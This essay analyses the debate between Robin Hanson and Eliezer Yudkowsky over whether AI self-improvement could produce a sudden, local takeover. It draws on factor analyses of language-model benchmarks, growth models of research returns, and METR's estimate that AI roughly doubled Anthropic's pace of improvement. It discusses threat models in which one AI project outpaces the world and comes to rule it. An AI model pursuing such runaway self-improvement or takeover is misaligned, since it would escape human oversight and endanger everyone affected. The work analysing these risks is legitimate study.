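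The other question is whether G and H rise together. Programming ability might grow enormously without improving a machine's ability to solve social problems or fight wars, and Hanson's discoverer needs such abilities to rule the world. Chalmers calls this "a substantive open question" but makes two points in support of his case. The correlation has to hold only for some type of system that people can build, not for all possible minds. And G need not improve H directly, as long as it improves the ability to create systems with H. For example, a brilliant designer may be unhappy and still know how to design a happy machine.

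Chalmers's conclusion is also weaker than foom. He allows decades for the step from machines slightly better than people to machines far better, and his argument doesn't require one project to take that step alone. Hanson's commentary on the paper called the conclusion too weak to be significant. According to Chalmers's *The Singularity: A Reply*, Hanson pointed out that average IQ scores already rise by about three points a decade and that culture keeps developing, so great increases in intelligence will come anyway. Chalmers replied that three points a decade is only 90 points in 300 years, far less than the change he had in mind. Hanson again chose not to argue that intelligence is many things, and he even treated a rise in IQ scores as growth in intelligence.

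### Fuzzy concepts and scale

Chalmers's argument requires abilities that increase together, and by the 2020s AI developers had built systems in which many did. In 2023 the blogger Scott Alexander used this experience to answer people who accuse believers in an intelligence explosion of treating intelligence as a pure essence. He compared intelligence to strength. The body contains no single quantity of strength, and a person can have strong legs and a weak grip. But measures of strength correlate, and everyone understands the claim that a weightlifter is stronger than a frail grandmother. Alexander argued that intelligence exists in the same fuzzy way. Developers of language models had found that larger networks with more data and computing power became better at a wide range of mental tasks, and they could increase intelligence without first settling what it is.

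Alexander's reply weakens the betterness parody on a point that the definitions don't address. If scale improves many abilities at once, developers don't need a grand theory. But rivals can buy scale too, so the reply supports broad progress much better than it supports a sudden victory by one small team. It also doesn't explain why the abilities improve together.

### The general factor in language models

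Several groups of researchers have applied Spearman's method to language models, with models in place of people and benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) in place of IQ tests. Early results partly conflicted. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a study of 29 models by Burnell and colleagues, which found separate factors for comprehension, reasoning and language modelling. Ilić and Gignac instead found a general factor in a much larger sample. The conflict is limited because the comprehension factor in the first study correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling.

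Two analyses from 2026 also found a strong general factor. Krakauer collected scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, although only 19 models had scores on all five main benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used a larger sample.

| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Share of variance on the first factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
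| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |

These shares are higher than the 40 to 60 percent typical of people, but the comparison is misleading because the models come from different years. As Krakauer points out, early models are bad at nearly everything and late ones are good at nearly everything. Suppose two skills are unrelated, but developers work on both, so scores on each rise by 10 points a year for seven years. If scores on each skill have a standard deviation of 5 points among models released in the same year, the correlation between the skills is zero within any year but about 0.94 across all seven.

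Krakauer therefore also analysed the models by period, using four benchmarks. The first component accounted for 92 percent of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80 percent among seven models from the following six months, and 64 percent among four models from September 2024 on, when developers began to release models that reason at length before answering. A second factor seemed to separate mathematics from factual recall. These results look like a general factor splitting into several, but four models are far too few to establish that. With four models and four tests, the first component would account for at least a third of the variance even if the scores were random.

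The research group Epoch AI found a somewhat weaker general factor in a broad collection of newer benchmarks. In its *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component captures about half the variance. The second is only borderline significant but easy to interpret. Models that score high on it are good at carrying out tasks on a computer and relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the name "Claudiness". In a separate comparison, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. The small gap suggests that a model's rank on one benchmark predicts its rank on a benchmark in another category nearly as well as on one in the same category, though here too the spread of release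 dates raises the correlations.

### Why the scores rise together

Epoch AI's post describes two possible worlds that closely match the positions of Yudkowsky and Hanson, and benchmark scores look about the same in both. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, each ability requires separate work, and scores rise together only because customers want models that can do many things and developers pay to improve each ability.

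The history of AI includes both narrow and general systems. AlphaGo played Go better than any person and could do nothing else. Early language models were trained only to predict the next word of text from the web, yet they outperformed specialized programs on many language tasks. That is good evidence that one training method can improve a range of abilities, which would be hard under Hanson's premise 3. Epoch AI took the Claudiness pattern as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and its models had not become exceptional at mathematics without further investment. It considered the large sums that developers spend on specialized training data to be stronger evidence.

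Another reason for caution about the general factor is that factor analyses mostly cover tasks with checkable answers, because benchmarks usually need them. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on these tasks and on open-ended ones. If they are right, models could have a strong general factor on benchmarks and still lag at the negotiation, leadership and political judgment that Hanson's discoverer uses to take over the world.

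Epoch AI suggests testing the two accounts with a benchmark that measures something unusual, to see whether the models with the highest general scores also do best on it. But outsiders don't know what developers included in the training data, so they can't tell what would be unusual for a model. If the contingent account is correct, developers have to pay for every gain, much as Hanson expected. Yet a developer with enough money can pay for gains in hundreds of abilities at once, so progress could be both piecemeal and fast.

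## What a self-improvement loop needs in order to take off

Premise 4 of the betterness argument is that theories which improve many abilities at once are rare. This matters only if an explosion needs such a theory. An ordinary feedback loop might be enough if each improvement makes the next one come sooner.

### Architecture and content

Hanson stated premise 4 more precisely in *Debating Yudkowsky*, written twelve days after the betterness post. He distinguished between a mind's architecture, meaning the few overall design features that help it think about anything, and its content, meaning the many particular things it knows and can do. He thought his dispute with Yudkowsky depended on how "chunky and powerful" the undiscovered insights into architecture are.

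For foom to happen, Hanson argued, many such insights would have to remain undiscovered, and each would have to work only in a mind rebuilt to use it, so that people couldn't apply them to themselves. One team would find an insight and build an AI around it. That AI would search for more insights better than all the other teams that share their results, rebuild itself around the next one, and repeat. Eventually it would learn so well that it could start with almost no knowledge and know more than the rest of the world within weeks. Hanson left out the advantages of silicon and self-modifying code because every competing team would have them.

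Yudkowsky's best-known evidence for powerful insights is the difference between humans and chimpanzees. He pointed to human dominance and to the fact that no chimpanzee can work as a scientist in human society. Hanson attributed human dominance to culture. He observed that whatever first appeared in humans made their population grow faster, as farming and industry did later, but did not immediately let them support a larger one. Better spreading of innovations would produce this pattern, so he concluded that any gain in brain architecture must have helped mainly with spreading them.

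His reply about scientists is weaker. He pointed out that chimpanzees can't hold even simple jobs for which they seem clever enough, because most animals refuse to take orders. Disobedience may explain why chimpanzees don't do such jobs, but even an obedient chimpanzee would presumably be unable to do physics.

Yudkowsky's other main case is science, a general method that produced new content in field after field. Hanson answered that science needed a large enough community, and that people had probably tried similar things many times on too small a scale. He also said, correctly, that nobody's brain had to change. But his answer allows that a general method can produce a lot of particular knowledge once enough minds use it, and an AI developer can run many copies of the same program.

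Hanson also argued that powerful insights are rare. Research on innovation finds that innovations with a wider scope are rarer and need more small innovations to support them. Few things have a wider scope than mental tasks in general. He also cited Eurisko, the AI program whose architecture Yudkowsky most respected. Its author, Doug Lenat, concluded that the main obstacle was a lack of content, because the more one knows, the faster one can learn.

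Lenat's conclusion counts against the importance of architecture, but it also describes a feedback loop. If knowledge speeds up learning, a system could accelerate by accumulating knowledge, without any new insight into how to think. Hanson admitted, though, that CYC, the system Lenat then filled with knowledge, still didn't learn fast. A commenter under the post suggested that research could accelerate in a similar way. If the best human AI researcher has H insights a week, the first superior AI researcher might have 10H or 100H, even if each one is small. Whether this leads to an explosion depends on how quickly further insights become harder to find.

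### Returns on reinvested thinking

The central question of Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) is how much additional thinking a mind gains by using its thinking to get more or faster hardware, or better algorithms. He calls this the return on "cognitive reinvestment".

He introduced the idea with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, but warned that he was not arguing by analogy. Physicists use k for the average number of neutrons that eventually result from one neutron. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out, and if it is above 1, the reaction grows. The Chicago pile had a k of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes. It grew this slowly because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons arrived late, and without them k was 0.9946. If the prompt neutrons, which are released immediately, had given a k of 1.0006 on their own, output would have doubled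 every tenth of a second. The speed of growth therefore depends on both how long each round takes and how much it returns.

Yudkowsky sketched three possibilities for AI:

- **Fizzle (k below 1).** Suppose that performance grows only with the logarithm of effort. Using base 2, 1,000 units of work then buy an improvement of 9.97 units. Reinvesting those raises the total to only 9.98, so the process has almost stopped after one round.
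- **Combustion (k slightly above 1).** AI gradually raises the growth rate of the world economy, and no single system contributes more than a tiny share of progress. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, who had not confirmed it.
- **Explosion (prompt k far above 1).** A system improves by rewriting its software or acquiring more computers, without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory.

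He supported the third possibility with human evolution. Going from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as going from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so each advance did not seem to require exponentially more natural selection. People also achieved the growth of farming, science and computing without being able to enlarge or speed up their own brains. Both facts suggest that returns could be high. But the first is about how hard it was to improve brains through natural selection, and engineers may find programs easier or harder to improve.

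### A simple growth model

Economists who study innovation have a model that makes the question more exact. Let S be the level of AI software, measured by how little computing power it needs to achieve a given result, and let L be the amount of research effort. Then

rate of improvement = L^λ × S^(1−β)

Here λ is the yield of added research effort and β is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. Dividing by S gives the growth rate, L^λ × S^(−β). If a fixed number of people do all the research, growth slows for any positive β. If the software does the research, so that L rises in proportion to S, the growth rate is proportional to S^(λ−β), and each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

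Suppose that the first doubling takes 12 months:

| | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1, β = 0.5 | 12 months | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 |
| λ = 1, β = 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| λ = 1, β = 1.5 | 12 months | 17 | 24 | 34 |

In the top row, the doubling times never add up to more than 41 months, however many doublings one includes. Nothing real can double without limit, so some constraint missing from the model must eventually stop the doubling. The bottom row resembles the storms of mutual improvement that Hanson said usually run out.

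Good's three steps describe every row, since the software keeps building better software in each one. The rows differ only in β, which can be measured without defining intelligence. A loop can explode if λ is greater than β, even if it is made of small improvements, and will slow down if β is greater than λ, even if it begins with a brilliant theory. The case for an explosion therefore needs evidence about returns to research, which Hanson had begun to supply in his own discussion of innovation, rather than the grand theory he asked to see.

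Researchers now have some of that evidence. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, show that while growth is steady, λ/β equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They assume that efficiency has tripled each year, and that the number of researchers and the computing power for experiments have roughly tripled as well. The ratio is therefore about 1, which is the borderline.

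In older industries, from agriculture to semiconductors, steady growth has required more and more research effort. Studies of software, including one by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson for the research group Forethought, also find that existing ideas don't make new ones easy enough to discover for progress to keep accelerating without more research effort. Progress in AI software might still accelerate, because the software can do some of the research.

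The simple model makes the strong assumption that doubling S doubles research effort. Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the connection with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. Tripling software efficiency raises the index by about seven points. For acceleration to sustain itself, those seven points have to roughly triple research effort, an increase of about 15 percent per point. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when researchers had found no clear gain in engineering productivity from AI. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain. That works out to 9 percent per point, somewhat more than half the required strength.

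Cunningham and colleagues think the average was very likely less than fourfold. But an average over 16 points is weak evidence about the latest one, and they expect the gain per point to be rising. In a July 2026 note for METR, an organization that evaluates advanced AI, two of them listed ways an acceleration might fizzle out, such as shortages of data or computing power for experiments. They did not find overwhelming evidence for any of these and could not rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration".

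### AI research at Anthropic

From August to October 2026, a small METR team spent eleven weeks examining how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, as Lorica recounts in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). The team reviewed staffing, computing power, employee surveys and scores for released and unreleased models, and interviewed about fifteen employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before.

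The public measurement behind this estimate is Anthropic's own version of the Capabilities Index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did from March 2024 until then, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. The team was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and it tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. Outsiders can't properly check that attribution because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

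A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger change in the work of researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why:

1. Better software is only one source of capability, alongside more computing power for training. To double the overall pace, software progress has to become perhaps two to three times as fast.
2. Software progress depends on experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, researchers have to work about four to nine times as fast, because the required speed-up is squared.
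3. Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, so the necessary speed-up keeps growing. Cotra's rough estimate for the present is tenfold.

This supports both sides of the older dispute. A tenfold speed-up in one input has only doubled the result, much as one neglected task held back the worker in the Amdahl example. Yet the result has doubled, and nobody announced a theory of intelligence first. Cotra notes that her estimate is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff report informally, but the match is weak confirmation. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) had criticized Anthropic's use of a similar staff survey because of its small sample, its framing, and the difficulty of answering such questions accurately.

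The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its "AI 2027" scenario, changed its predictions within days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI had sped up progress to 1.7 times the rate it would otherwise have. Crediting AI with 80 percent of the increase from 1 to 1.9 gives roughly the same figure. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up this large by November below 4 percent.

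All of them now think that an AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Their simpler methods mostly extend recent trends and give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. These methods share much of the same evidence, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. If METR has misjudged how much of the acceleration AI caused, several of the forecasts will be wrong.

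Progress can also speed up without sustaining its own acceleration. Burtsev's *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a reproduction number that works much like Yudkowsky's k. The effects of an improvement grow from one development cycle to the next if this number is above 1 and fade if it is below 1. In his basic model, a laboratory can become more productive and progress faster while the number stays the same. METR's result is therefore good evidence that AI feeds back into AI research, but weaker evidence that the reproduction number is above 1.

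METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Cunningham and colleagues describe how a spurt could end. If a program already uses its chips at 50 percent efficiency, AI can at most double that efficiency. Processes that AI does not speed up would also limit the overall speedup, as in the Amdahl example. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, which could speed up algorithmic progress long before it speeds up the rest of the economy.

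### General methods or more content

Hanson predicted in 2011 that future superintelligences would owe their broad abilities mainly to "vast mental content and computational resources", with general architecture a minor addition. Figures collected by Cunningham and colleagues allow a rough check. The computing power that developers use for training has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Better methods also reduce the computing power needed for a given result, by a factor of three each year according to one estimate and ten according to another. On a logarithmic scale, better methods account for about two fifths of the combined growth by the first estimate and three fifths by the second, and both shares are too large to call minor.

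Some of this progress in methods may really be progress in content. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that most of the progress comes from better data, including more carefully filtered training text and costly material for the later stages of training. The gains from better methods also depend on scale. Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimated that the methods used in the first stage of training improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones, so a better algorithm may be worth little to a team without many computers.

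Hanson was therefore largely right about the importance of computing power and content, but less right about how machines would acquire the content. The early language models took in content on many subjects at once through one general training method, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected. A self-improvement loop can run under these conditions if AI helps produce the data as well as the algorithms, and Cunningham and colleagues think AI systems could help design future training material.

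### One project or many

Hanson's later posts concentrate on whether one project could improve much faster than the rest. In "I Still Don't Get Foom", from 2014, he argued that a mind made of many modules has no single place where a project could improve the mind's intelligence. Developers all over the world already look for better modules, and he asked what would let one small team outdo them all. Firms also improve themselves slowly. They spend revenue on better tools and staff, which bring in more revenue, but their competitors copy much of what works. Although Hanson doubts foom, he expects artificial life to conquer the earth eventually, under rulers unlikely to resemble us much, according to Hanania, who interviewed him in 2023.

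In the growth model, a small lead becomes a large one when returns accelerate. If two laboratories follow the accelerating path in the top row of the table, one three months behind the other, and neither learns from the other, the follower's software is 9.6 times better than at the start when the leader's is 16 times better. When the leader reaches 64, the follower is at about 25. On the slowing path in the bottom row, the follower is at 15 when the leader reaches 16. A local explosion therefore needs both accelerating returns and a leader that keeps its discoveries secret.

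Anthropic told METR that it made redactions to remove information that could speed up other developers, which implies that those developers could use it. Lifland and colleagues doubt that such secrecy would hold against a government. They think China could probably steal the recipe for training an AI able to replace human researchers, and perhaps the finished model too.

Other companies besides Anthropic have a loop too. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to running AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. When METR included models from all developers in its analysis, the estimated acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. Anthropic might therefore be accelerating more than its rivals, but METR suggested that the analysis may instead have understated the abilities of Anthropic's earlier models, or that other companies may tune their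 models more closely to benchmarks.

The gap looks larger in commercial figures. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that Anthropic's revenue has been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold. Revenue pays for computing power, so this difference could widen a technical lead, but sales also depend on prices and products. Both companies are very different from the tiny project Hanson describes, which nobody has reason to fear. Anthropic already has large revenues, many researchers and outside evaluators, and a speed-up of 1.7 is a long way from overtaking the rest of the world combined within weeks.
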